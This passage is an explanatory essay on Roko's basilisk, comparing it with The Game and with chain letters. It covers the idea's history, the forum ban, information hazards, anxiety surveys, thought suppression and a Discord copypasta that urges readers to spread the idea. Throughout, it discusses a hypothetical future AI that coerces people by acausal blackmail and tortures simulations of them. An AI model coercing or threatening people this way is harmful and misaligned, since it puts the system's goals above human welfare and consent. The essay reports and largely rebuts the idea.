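# Roko's basilisk compared to a chain letter and to The Game

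## What Roko's basilisk is, and who compared it to The Game and to a chain letter

Roko's basilisk is a 2010 thought experiment about a possible future superintelligent AI that would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. In most tellings, the AI is no threat to people who have never heard of it, so explaining the idea to someone seems to put them in danger. People online have made a running joke of this. On 22 February 2013, Jay Rishel told the science fiction writer Charles Stross on Twitter that the basilisk was like a "grown up version of The Game", a mind game that you lose whenever you think of it. Rishel complained that Stross had just made everybody lose, and that Rishel's retweet had made all of Rishel's friends lose too.

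The retweet also suggests a likeness to a chain letter, a message containing instructions to copy it to others, usually with a promise of luck or a threat.

### The basilisk in popular accounts

A user called Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written a lot about how to make a superintelligence safe. The post is full of the forum's jargon, and the version that circulates is a retelling, which goes roughly as follows.

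Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI is benevolent and could prevent an enormous number of deaths, so more people die each day it doesn't exist. It therefore has reason to wish that people in its past had worked harder on building it. It can't contact them, but they can work out for themselves that such an AI might punish those who didn't help, and this fear may lead them to help. The fear only works if the AI is the kind that really would punish them, so once it exists, it does. It can even punish people who have died, by reconstructing them as simulations and torturing the simulations.

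LessWrong's users mostly rejected this argument. According to *Roko's Basilisk*, the entry on the forum's wiki, they objected that an AI that already exists would only waste resources by torturing people over their past decisions. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, observed that people who bring up the basilisk on other sites show little interest in Roko's specific claims and tend to discuss older ideas he had cited or Yudkowsky's decision to ban the topic.

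Writers also disagree about whom the AI would punish. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki, first says that the AI would punish everyone who failed to help, including people who merely knew of the possibility, and only later limits the punishment to those who knew in advance how important the task was. Know Your Meme's *Roko's Basilisk* (2018) also starts with anyone who did not help, and mentions hearing about the idea only to explain the name. In *Roko's Basilisk* (2025), Felton suggests that the AI might reserve its worse punishments for people who knew. Roko's own post concerned a narrower group, potential donors who already knew about threats to humanity's survival.

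The comparison with The Game makes sense only for versions of Roko's basilisk in which knowing about the AI puts a person at risk of punishment. If the AI were going to torture everyone who didn't help create it, whether or not they had heard of it, reading about it would not increase the reader's danger.

### The name

A basilisk is a legendary reptile whose look kills. David Langford borrowed the word for "BLIT", a short story published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988, about images that crash the human mind much as bad data crashes a computer program. A terrorist named Robbo stencils one of these images, the Parrot, on walls, wearing goggles that distort his own view of it. The police arrest him, and four of them die when they look at the stencil. In his cell, Robbo starts to remember bits of the Parrot. He tries not to think about them, but his brain puts the pattern together anyway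 and he dies. Players of The Game face a similar difficulty, because they lose whenever they think about it.

A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out the resemblance to Langford's images in a comment on Roko's original post. For some months afterwards, people commonly called the post "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki, another user, cousin_it, introduced the name "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011, and it started trending on Google only in late 2012, a few months before Rishel's tweet.

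Roko's basilisk only loosely resembles Langford's image, which damages the brain as soon as someone sees it. A reader of Roko's post may well lose sleep, but the punishment comes only if somebody builds the AI and the AI carries out the threat.

### The Game

Players of The Game usually give three rules. Everyone in the world is always playing, and nobody can refuse or stop. You lose whenever you think about The Game. You must announce each loss, by saying "I just lost The Game" to whoever is in the room or posting it online.

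In a common variant of the first rule, only people who know about The Game are playing. This variant is the closest to the basilisk, because a person enters by finding out. The two versions differ little in practice, since someone who has never heard of The Game cannot think about it, and so cannot lose, even if the rules count them as a player. Players disagree about whether someone who hears an announcement and asks "What is The Game?" has already lost or has to understand the rules first. Some groups also allow a grace period after a loss, from three seconds to half an hour, in which to forget about The Game again.

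Under most versions of The Game nobody can win, so the only strategy is to make other people lose. Players say the name aloud, hide notes, write the name on walls and banknotes, and wear it on T-shirts. In 2009 users of the message board 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's online poll of influential people so that the initials of the top 21 names spelled "marblecake also the game". Several schools and some internet forums, including Something Awful, banned The Game, so LessWrong's ban on the basilisk is less unusual than it sounds. The webcomic *xkcd* instead declared its readers the winners in March 2008.

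The origin of The Game is uncertain, but the usual hypothesis traces it to Finchley Central, a game named after a London Underground station, in which players take turns naming stations. In 1976, members of the Cambridge University Science Fiction Society invented a variant in which the first person to think of Finchley Central loses. This is a guess, but the station may have dropped out once the joke reached people who did not know the London map, so that players lost by thinking of the game itself. Former members of the society have remarked on the resemblance between their variant and The Game, but the first known mention of The Game in its present form is a 2002 blog post, whose author had learned of it online about six months earlier.

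The Cambridge variant already had the feature that makes The Game hard to put out of mind. Trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it back more often than leaving it alone would, an effect psychologists call ironic processing.

### Who made the comparison

Rishel's tweet plainly mocks the basilisk by putting a threat of torture by a superintelligence on a level with a schoolyard prank. Stross published a blog post about the basilisk the next day, and RationalWiki's editors later put the tweet at the top of their article, directly above Roko's remark, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." The pairing is odd for an article partly meant to comfort people. The editors wrote it because distressed LessWrong readers had been emailing them for help with an idea that the forum would not discuss, and one section addresses those readers directly.

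It is hard to tell how many such readers there were. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, 142 people (8.8%) said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The remaining 1,275 had felt none. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole readership, but they do suggest that the people the joke was aimed at existed and that most people around LessWrong were not among them.

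Other writers have also used The Game to explain the basilisk. Overthinking It's *Is Pokémon Go a Malevolent, Superintelligent Artificial Consciousness from the Future?* (13 July 2016) is a comic essay that includes a fairly careful account of it. The essay explains that the AI has no incentive to blackmail people who are unaware of it, but that anyone who knows about it becomes a target. It then adds in brackets, "P.S. you just lost The Game". The joke works because it comes right after that explanation, so a reader who knows The Game has a small, harmless experience of what was just described. One such reader cursed the author for it in the comments. The author has little patience with the argument but some sympathy for people it upsets, and admits to belonging to the anxious group most likely to take it badly.

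Both uses appear together in a thread from around 2024 on Lemmy, a network of linked discussion forums. Someone who had come across a video about the basilisk summarized the idea and said it was a little reminiscent of The Game. The most upvoted reply, with more than a hundred upvotes, called both infohazards, short for information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information. It described the basilisk as the kind that is "really dumb if you think about it" and The Game as the kind that is "really funny". The commenter also reported having just lost, and another person announced a loss too and wondered whether The Game was a sort of virus. When someone complained that the loser could have kept quiet, a third person told them to read the rules again. The Game had made these people lose within minutes, as its rules provide. The basilisk prompted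 a long argument about simulations and whether a future AI would bother, which takes up much of the rest of the thread.

An undated image meme, whose text survives on a page of notes called *Basilisk in loco*, contrasts The Game with the basilisk. It uses a stock template that sets a feeble "Virgin" beside an impressive "Chad". The Game is the Virgin, "completely inconsequential" and "not even a memetic hazard" (an idea that is dangerous to know). The basilisk is the Chad, because the penalty for failure is eternal suffering. Like Rishel's version, the meme is a joke, but it emphasizes the difference in penalty that Rishel's version downplays.

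Academic work contains only slight evidence of the comparison with The Game. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Singler (2017), examines the thought experiment as a case of implicit religion and considers what it owes to older religious arguments. Its bibliography lists Know Your Meme's entry on The Game and Langford's "BLIT". This shows that Singler had The Game in mind, but not what she thought of the similarity.

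Many writers also warn readers that learning about the basilisk endangers them, but don't mention The Game. The Ghost in My Machine (2017), a horror site, ends its entry by advising readers not even to think about the subject, then tells them it is already too late. Cannon (2022), in *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology*, asks whether the reader has heard of the basilisk, then writes, "Gulp. Too late." The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* congratulates readers on a lifetime of terrorised agony before calling the idea stupid. By 2025 such warnings had become a standard way to introduce the subject, and Felton's headline that March warned of a thought experiment "you might regret reading about". The basilisk was by then well enough known for jokes unrelated to the danger of hearing about it. That September, according to Know Your Meme, people noticed that an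 executive working on Meta's AI glasses was named Rocco Basilico.

Nobody quoted so far calls the basilisk a chain letter, and that comparison has no author as identifiable as Rishel. It seems to come from the basilisk being grouped with internet folklore, which also includes chain letters. David Auerbach's article in *Slate*, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" (July 2014), placed the basilisk among the internet's urban legends, and The Last Word on Nothing classes it as internet folklore. Curses that affect whoever reads about them are common in that folklore.

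A chain letter ends by telling the reader to send it on, but the basilisk usually comes with the opposite instruction. The Ghost in My Machine, for example, ends by telling the reader not to share the subject or talk about it. A commenter under the Overthinking It essay made a similar point while comparing the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God. The commenter wrote that someone persuaded by Pascal ought to tell as many people as possible, while someone persuaded by Roko ought to keep as many people as possible from finding out.

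## Whether hearing of the basilisk is enough to involve you

Keeping people from learning about the basilisk protects them only if learning about it puts them in danger. In The Game, hearing "you just lost" is clearly enough to make anyone who accepts the rules lose, because the rules define losing as thinking about The Game. The rules settle this, just as the rules of chess settle whether a position is checkmate.

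"You are now in danger from the basilisk" is a prediction about an AI that doesn't exist yet, so it could be false even if everyone on a forum agreed that reading Roko's post condemns the reader. It would be false if nobody ever built such an AI, or if somebody built one and it didn't carry out the punishment. A person who finds The Game silly can ignore it and at worst annoy their friends. Ignoring the basilisk is probably safe too, but that is because the prediction is a bad one, not because the person finds it silly.

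### What a person has to know

The disagreement over whom the AI would punish is mostly about what a person must know before it could punish them.

Roko's condition for punishment was narrow, but a person could meet it without ever having heard of the basilisk. The AI might punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (risks to humanity's survival) and who gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Roko expected people who ignored the problem to enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while some of those working on it, "say, the least generous half", went through a living hell.

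Roko then added that donors might take the threat into account and give more, but that the AI would be even likelier to want to punish people who thought like that. According to LessWrong's wiki, this was because people who had thought about the argument had a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads, so the threat could reach them. According to *Roko's basilisk*, some commenters concluded that reading the post had already made things worse for them, since the AI would know that they had read it and still not donated everything. This is close to the popular version, although these commenters were mostly people who already worried about existential risk.

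Yudkowsky's condition is much harder to meet. He told Roko that a superintelligence could have a motive to carry out the blackmail only if somebody thought about it "in sufficient detail". The wiki explains why the detail matters, using two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows the program exactly, so she can work out what Bob will do before he exists, which gives her a reason to pay. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the blackmailer will do, with no message passing between them.

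Suppose Alice has only a vague idea that somebody like Bob might turn up. The real Bob has no influence on what she imagines, and his best outcome is that she believes in the punishment and he never has to carry it out. A person who has read a forum post is in this second position. In 2010 Yudkowsky wasn't sure that even he knew enough detail, and in 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, H. P. Lovecraft's fictional book of forbidden lore, because "you would still need fairly detailed knowledge of Cthulhu" before Cthulhu came for your soul.

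In the popular version, hearing of the basilisk is enough to involve you. RationalWiki's article warns that reading it exposes the reader to hypothetical punishment. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says that anyone exposed to the basilisk has to decide whether to help create it, but adds that everything depends on whether you believe in it, which would exclude most people who hear of it. Auerbach's *Slate* article limited the danger to people who accept the premises and commit themselves to dealing with the AI. Popular accounts often fail to separate hearing from believing, and the joke about The Game works only if hearing is enough.

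The Game therefore fits the popular version best. It would match Roko's condition only if well-informed donors were the only people who could lose, and they lost by keeping some of their money. Yudkowsky's reply does sound like The Game, because he orders people in capital letters not to think about something. But meeting his condition takes much more than the passing thought that loses The Game.

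Even the popular version of the basilisk only roughly matches The Game. A player can forget The Game for years and then lose again on remembering it, whereas in that version of the basilisk, hearing of it once involves a person permanently. That person can also escape punishment by helping to build the AI, but a player of The Game can't avoid losing by working at it.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) introduced the basilisk to readers of a sports and culture site as a favourite of "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". If hearing of it were enough, as the popular version claims, every reader who had come for the sport would now be a target, whereas under Roko's condition most of them would be as safe as before.

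### An older parallel

According to a RationalWiki footnote, many theologians, particularly Christian and Muslim ones, have held a similar view: people who die without hearing of the true religion will be saved, or God will give them a chance to accept it, while people who heard the truth and rejected it go to Hell. On this view, preaching puts listeners at risk, much as explaining the basilisk supposedly does.

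This is in one way a better comparison than The Game, because the theologians also made a claim about what will happen, and could be wrong. But the missionary can reply that the message benefits those who accept it. Roko's post offered no reward for helping the AI beyond escaping the punishment, so someone who believed it would have little reason to tell anyone who didn't already know.

### Whether it is an information hazard

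The Lemmy commenter called both The Game and the basilisk infohazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) applies the term to true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sets false information aside because many of the ways such information causes harm are obvious.

The Game fits the definition of an information hazard because the information about its existence and rules is true, and learning it does a small harm. Bostrom describes a "distraction hazard", in which information draws our attention to something when we would rather think about something else, and gives the example of an advertising jingle that loops in the mind. The Game distracts people in a similar way, and its rules count each thought of it as a loss.

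If the basilisk's threat were real, two other types of information hazard would apply. In a "knowing-too-much hazard", having some information makes a person a target. Bostrom's example is the death of Stalin's second wife in 1932, apparently by suicide, which officials attributed to appendicitis. People who knew the real cause were in grave danger, and two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later executed after a supposedly unrelated trial. In a "commitment hazard", information weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom introduces it with blackmail, which can't take place while the target is unaware of the threat. An ordinary blackmailer tells the victim about the threat, but the basilisk can't, so the victim has to work it out or hear about it from someone else.

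If the threat is not real, the statement "a future AI will punish you for reading this" is false information, and Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes it. But true information can still do harm by combining with a person's false or incomplete beliefs, which Bostrom calls an "ideological hazard". In his example, Bob believes that he must do whatever a certain scripture says. The scripture says to drink sea water, but Bob hasn't read that page yet. Telling him what it says would harm him, even though the information is true.

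Roko's argument may badly frighten someone who already accepts its premises about AI and decision-making, even if its conclusion is wrong. To anyone else, it is just an odd idea from an internet forum. Bostrom's term for the fright would be a "psychological reaction hazard", in which information makes the person who receives it unhappy. If the basilisk is false, all that remains is this distress and anything people do because of it.

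### The evidence of distress

Some of this distress came before the post. Roko wrote in it that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organization Yudkowsky had co-founded, had worried about the idea to the point of "terrible nightmares". Roko was an intern there at the time, and the person wished to remain anonymous. When Yudkowsky deleted the post, he wrote that it had caused psychological damage to at least some readers, but did not say how many.

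Roko's own regret is better documented. In December 2010 he returned to the forum and said he wished he had never come across the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He regretted a whole set of ideas, including the basilisk. He also seems to have thought the danger was real, since he put its probability at about 1 in 500.

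The best figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from the survey reported in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents. About half of them answered the question about anxiety, and about one in five of those had felt some.

The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk, and the answers make that one in five look less alarming. More people reported some worry here, 804 of 1,518, perhaps because they hadn't counted a few seconds of worry as anxiety. Of the 804, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and four chose "years". Only 75 people (5.1%) thought that Roko's argument was correct, so most of those who had been anxious didn't fully accept it. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have felt anxious.

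People badly hurt by the forum's ideas may have skipped its survey, so these figures could be too low. They are still hard to reconcile with The Nation (2025), which called the basilisk a traumatizing thought experiment for "many Rationalists", members of the community around LessWrong. The basilisk badly hurt a few people and made far more briefly uneasy.

The most serious case in which the basilisk comes up is that of Ziz LaSota, who led a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community. Beam (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe she would be tortured until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. According to *The Nation*, she thought of her group as the only true Rationalists, the ones intent on solving the basilisk. When Beam's article appeared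 in July 2025, six people were dead, and LaSota and her followers were in jail.

LaSota's fear was close to the reverse of Roko's. Roko's imagined AI was benevolent and punished people who did too little, while the ones she feared were "all unfriendly A.I.s", acting as a coalition against someone who was trying to help. Her blog is good evidence of her fear, but it doesn't show that the fear led to any of the deaths. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in the same community, placed the blame more broadly, telling Beam that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

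### Trying not to think about it

Telling frightened readers to think about something else may make them think about the basilisk more. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues tested similar advice in 1987. They asked students to say aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, the students thought of it more than once a minute. When the researchers then told them to think of a white bear for another five minutes, they thought of it more often than a second group who had been free to do so from the start.

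Wegner later explained this with two mental processes, one that looks for something else to think about and one that checks whether the unwanted thought has come back. Checking requires keeping the thought in mind in some form, so it tends to bring the thought back. This ironic processing makes The Game hard to put out of mind. In a second experiment, the researchers told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and these students had less of a rebound afterwards.

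A player of The Game who tries not to think about it will keep losing, because even one thought of it counts as a loss. Thinking about a red Volkswagen instead might help for a while, until the player starts to associate the car with The Game.

The advice fails for other reasons with the basilisk. It comes too late in the popular version, because the reader has already heard of the basilisk, and it is unnecessary in Yudkowsky's version, because an unwanted thought about a torturing AI contains none of the detail he said a blackmailer would need. Ironic processing does matter for the distress, because someone who is told a thought is dangerous and tries to suppress it has a good chance of thinking it more often, and may take each return as a sign that something is wrong. This may be part of why people prone to obsessive thoughts did worse in the survey, though the survey can't show that.

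### Ways out

One way out of The Game is "Anti-Mindvirus", an *xkcd* strip in which the cartoonist Randall Munroe declared his readers the winners. He had no more authority to do this than anyone had to enrol the whole world in The Game. The rules are whatever the players accept, so a player who accepts the strip is out, at least until a friend refuses to recognize it. Some players hold that The Game will end when the British prime minister announces on television that "The Game is up", and that would work equally well.

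Someone worried about the basilisk needs a reason to think its prediction is false. A cartoonist can't release them by declaring it over, as with The Game. The argument relies on several premises and fails if any of them is false. One premise is that a simulation of you, built long after your death, would be you. RationalWiki's editors note that if you don't believe this, torturing the simulation is no threat to you, however unpleasant it is for the simulation. They compare it to sticking pins in a voodoo doll, which affects only people who believe in voodoo.

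In this respect, the basilisk is more like The Game than it first seems. An AI gains nothing by threatening people who won't respond, so someone who has heard of the basilisk might still avoid being involved by refusing to play.

Roko proposed a way out that accepted the argument's premises. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Someone who firmly committed to donating any winnings to AI research and then bought a ticket would have kept their side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

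For people who reject the premises but are frightened anyway, RationalWiki suggests spending time with people who have never heard of the basilisk and talking to them about other things. If that doesn't help, it recommends seeing a therapist, who will have met many people who know their fears are unreasonable.

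## How the basilisk is passed on, compared with a chain letter

In the popular version of the basilisk, people become targets by hearing about it, so the danger spreads only when people talk about it. By contrast, the folklorist Daniel VanArsdale counts a text as a chain letter only if it "explicitly" asks for copies, according to Smithsonian magazine. Roko's post contains no such request, but a later text about the basilisk does.

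### The parts of a chain letter

Letters supposedly written by God circulated in Europe for centuries. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) describes how shorter, more secular letters appeared in the United States after 1900, offering good luck to people who copied them and bad luck to people who didn't. Billions of these circulated over the next hundred years.

One chain letter reached Oliver Goodenough, a legal scholar, in Vermont on 30 March 1994. It appeared in *Nature* that September with a letter to the journal by Goodenough and Dawkins (1994), *The 'St Jude' mind virus*. The Paper Chain Letter Archive has the text, signed "St. Jude", under the title *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994).

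The St Jude letter opens with a hook to keep the recipient reading: "This paper has been sent to you for Luck." It then promises good luck within four days if the reader sends it on. The reader must make 20 copies and pass the letter on within 96 hours. They must not send money, because "faith has no price", which distinguishes the letter from those that are really pyramid schemes. VanArsdale has a shorthand for these details. In an example from the Paper Chain Letter Archive, "q5n28d1w4" describes a letter with a quota of 5 copies, a list of 28 names, a deadline of one day and a wait of four. The St Jude letter has a quota of 20, no list of names, and four days for both the deadline and the wait.

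The threat comes entirely through stories about earlier recipients. Dolan Fairchild didn't believe the letter, threw it away and died nine days later. Carl Dobbit forgot about the deadline and lost his job, then found the letter again, mailed 20 copies and got a better job. A young woman in California put off retyping a faded copy, had expensive trouble with her car, and got a new one when she finally retyped the letter. The last two stories suggest to a reader who has missed the deadline that it isn't too late.

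The letter had clearly passed through many hands by 1994. Its first paragraph places the original in New England, but a later paragraph has the chain coming from "Venezula". VanArsdale found that copying errors, offhand comments and deliberate changes built up in luck letters over the decades, and that some of them helped a letter compete with others. The story of the faded copy may be one of these additions, since it gives anyone holding a barely legible letter a reason to retype it.

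### Sentences that ask for copies

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about texts of this kind in his *Scientific American* column. Blackmore, in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, describes the examples his readers sent in. The simplest, "Copy me!", gives nobody a reason to obey. Others added a threat, such as "Say me or I'll put a curse on you", or a promise of three wishes, and the last were full chain letters. Hofstadter called the incentive "bait", according to the blog post *Bait breakdown* (2011). A message to a linguists' mailing list, *Viral marketing, going viral*, dates the column to January 1983 and suggests that people now say things "go viral" because of Hofstadter's and Dawkins's popular writing.

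Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme", developed the comparison with viruses in *Viruses of the Mind* (1991). He argued that a virus needs an environment that readily copies information accurately and readily follows the instructions in it. Cells do both with DNA, and computers do both with programs. Human brains are less reliable, but they do both well enough to spread playground crazes and, in Dawkins's view, religions. The St Jude letter needs a person who will copy the text and follow its instructions.

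Dawkins did not think every popular idea was a virus. People recommend a useful program because they have tried it, whereas a computer virus spreads only because it contains the instruction "Spread me". He grouped science with the useful programs because scientists test ideas before accepting them.

Percival's *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* objects that this picture understates how much truth and logic help theories survive, and exaggerates how helpless people are against infection. The basilisk does not fit either view well. LessWrong's users were hardly helpless, since they examined the argument and mostly rejected it, but the idea spread anyway.

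### How many people have to obey

Suppose a chain letter asks each recipient to send 20 copies, and a share *p* of them comply while the rest throw it away. Each letter then leads to 20*p* new ones on average, so one initial letter leads to an average of (20*p*)ⁿ letters in round *n*.

If 5% comply, 20*p* is 1, and a thousand letters in circulation are still a thousand after ten rounds. At 6%, each round is 1.2 times the size of the last, and the thousand become about 6,200. At 4%, the multiplier is 0.8, and about 107 remain. Ten rounds would last 40 days if everybody took the full 96 hours.

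A threat therefore doesn't have to frighten many people. The story of Dolan Fairchild's death could turn a dying chain into a growing one by convincing just two more readers in every hundred. If everyone complied, the eighth round alone would contain 25.6 billion letters, about three for every person now alive, so nearly everyone must ignore them.

A chain keeps going if the share of readers who comply is at least one divided by the number of copies each must send. With a quota of five copies, 20% of readers need to comply, and with a quota of 100, only 1% do. But copying and posting 100 letters is a lot of work, so a writer who sets the quota that high will probably lose some of the people who would have sent 20.

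These are averages, and most chains fall well below them. If 5% of readers comply, a letter sent to one reader has a 95% chance of ending with that reader.

### A petition against the Iraq war

Researchers can't usually see who passed a chain letter to whom. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, got round this by studying an email petition from 2002 and 2003 against the coming war in Iraq. Its instructions, preserved in their *Samples of Iraq War Petition*, told recipients to paste the text into a new email, add their name below the others and send it to everyone they knew. The petition had no quota, deadline or curse, though it warned of a third world war. It grew out of a hoax or a misunderstanding, but almost everyone who signed it seems to have thought it was genuine.

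Since each person added a name, every copy listed the people it had passed through. The researchers searched the public archives of mailing lists and found 637 copies with different lists of names. They treated each list as a path from the first signer to the last, then combined the paths into a family tree. The paths didn't fit together perfectly, because some people had rearranged the names or replaced them with those of politicians. To get a tree, the researchers had to drop the 483 links between names, out of 19,784, that had the least support from other copies. After some pruning, the tree contained 18,119 people.

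The petition's tree was extremely thin, although people generally sent the petition to many others at once, which one would expect to produce a wide, shallow tree. About 94% of the signers had exactly one successor, the median signer was 288 steps from the start, and no generation had more than 82 people. When the researchers simulated a simple epidemic among the 4.4 million members of the LiveJournal network, the median was only 5 steps and the widest generation had 9,625 people. They came close to the real shape once they let the simulated people take very different lengths of time to respond and often reply to everyone on the email instead of forwarding it to their own friends.

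Selection bias is a simpler explanation for the long, thin shape of these chains. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Supporting Information*, modelled another email petition, in support of American public radio, by assuming that each signer sent it to 30 people and that on average slightly fewer than one of the 30 signed. They kept only the rare simulated chains that grew about as large as the real one, and these were also long and thin. Part of the reason is that researchers see only the copies that somebody posts in public, so most side branches never show up. Most chain emails also probably fail early, so the petitions that researchers can study may be very unusual (Good Authority, *Selection bias in the study of chain emails*, 2010).

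The visible tree was also only part of the full tree. In a follow-up paper, *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell estimated that about 173,000 people had signed. They counted an average of 20.37 addressees in 147 petition emails with intact headers, which implies roughly 3.5 million emails. The estimate assumes that signers decided independently whether to post their copies, which they acknowledge is too simple because friends often posted to the same mailing list.

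These figures imply that about 5% of the emails produced a signature, the same as the break-even rate for a letter asking for 20 copies. In any finished chain, every signer except the first has one predecessor, so the average signer recruits just under one other person. Dividing that by 20.37 gives about 5% whatever the petition was about, so the match doesn't confirm the arithmetic.

### Why people heard of the basilisk

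Roko thought the threat was a reason to change the AI design that Yudkowsky had proposed. He did not write his post to recruit helpers for the AI, and he did not ask readers to copy it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Because he wanted the design changed, he had a reason to tell people who might influence how an AI was designed, but anyone else who believed him had a reason to keep quiet to spare others.

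Yudkowsky thought that even an unproven danger was a reason for silence. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic. He later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked that Roko, who believed he had invented an idea that would get people tortured, had "promptly posted it to the public Internet". He also admitted that he hadn't made clear that his anger didn't mean he thought Roko was right. Many outsiders concluded that both he and his forum believed Roko.

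The ban lasted until October 2015, and it made the basilisk far more interesting than the post had. Few people want to read a dense argument about decision theory, but many want to know what a forum devoted to reasoning considers too dangerous to discuss. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The ban also prevented LessWrong's users from explaining there that they had mostly rejected the argument, so other people pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of the discussion.

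It is hard to say how often censorship backfires like this because, as one LessWrong user pointed out when the ban ended, nobody hears about the censorship that works. Golub and Jackson found the same problem with chain letters. The effect was also slow here, with searches for the basilisk picking up only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. But the ban features so heavily in later accounts that it must have been a large part of the attraction.

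Those accounts often came with a mock warning. The person who started the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (June 2014) told newcomers that the post might have put a perfect future simulation of them in danger of eternal torture. Lucia's *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible* (2017), on The Ghost in My Machine, presented the basilisk as a creature that might be impossible to contain, because nobody can warn others against thinking of it without mentioning it. She joked that deleting Roko's post may have been part of the creature's plan.

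A mock warning serves the same purpose as a chain letter's hook and threat, but it usually doesn't include an instruction to copy. People repeat the story because they find it funny or creepy. The "Trojan horse" in Dawkins's essay is a better comparison for this than the virus. It is a destructive program that can't copy itself and relies on people to copy it because of its "pornographic or otherwise appealing content".

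The story also changed as people repeated it, much as luck letters do. Roko had argued that a certain kind of AI would punish people and that nobody should build it. In many retellings, the moral is that you should help build it. RationalWiki's article described the basilisk as an argument used to solicit donations, and other sites made similar claims, although nobody had produced an example of anyone using it that way. The changed version gives the reader something to do, which a chain letter about the basilisk would need.

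### The Discord copypasta

Somebody eventually wrote a chain letter about the basilisk. It is a copypasta, a block of text that people copy and paste. One version circulated on the chat platform Discord, cut to fit the 2,000-character limit. A longer version begins and ends with "IMPORTANT: READ THIS" between warning signs.

The text first summarizes the popular version of the basilisk. It then says that the AI would not waste computing power on people who had never thought about it, but that by reading this far "you have ruined your defense of ignorance". The writer assumes that most readers can't program an AI and suggests donating to AI research or, more easily, spreading the text, on the grounds that the basilisk is more likely to exist if more people know about it. The writer asks readers to paste the text on Discord servers and all their social media accounts, to tell their friends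 to do the same, and perhaps to put up posters with a QR code.

| Part | St Jude letter | Discord copypasta |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The letter has gone round the world and brings luck | "IMPORTANT: READ THIS" |
| Promise | Good luck within four days | None, apart from a chance of escaping punishment |
| Threat | Stories of death, a lost job and car trouble | Eternal torture in a simulation |
| Instruction | Send copies to people who need luck | Paste the text everywhere and get friends to do so |
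| Number of copies | 20 | Not specified |
| Deadline | 96 hours | None |

The missing number hardly matters on Discord, where pasting takes a few seconds and one message can reach a whole server. If 500 people read it, the chain keeps going as long as one of them pastes it in another server of the same size. The missing deadline is a bigger weakness, because readers can put off passing the message on forever.

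But the lack of a date also makes the threat harder to disprove. Someone who throws away the St Jude letter and is in good health a fortnight later has some evidence against it. The basilisk's punishment would come after death, if at all, so remaining unharmed during life is no evidence against it. Dawkins similarly argued that a computer virus set to go off on a particular date can do any amount of damage, provided it has had time to spread first.

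The copypasta gives a better reason for copying than the St Jude letter, which never explains how posting 20 sheets of paper would bring anybody luck. Publicity might really help to get an AI built, but it would also help to bring about the punishment. The text concedes that if nobody knew about the basilisk, nobody would build it and there would be nothing to fear. A person who believes the copypasta and pastes it is therefore putting everyone who reads it in danger, whereas sending the St Jude letter to friends can seem like a kindness to the sender. The copypasta ends by telling readers that it is too late to save themselves, which leaves them little reason to obey. Most of the people who pasted it were probably joking, as Rishel was when he retweeted Stross.

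### Copying in The Game

The Game doesn't need a separate instruction to pass it on, because each announced loss makes other players lose and leads anyone who doesn't know The Game to ask about it. It spreads without a promise or a threat, and players don't have to believe anything.

The Game also gets many more chances to spread than a chain letter. Someone who receives the St Jude letter usually decides only once whether to make the copies. A player who loses The Game once a week makes 52 announcements a year. If one of each player's announcements brings in a new player, and nobody quits, the number of players doubles that year. Someone who remembers the basilisk doesn't have to tell anyone.

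## Whether the comparison refutes the argument for the threat

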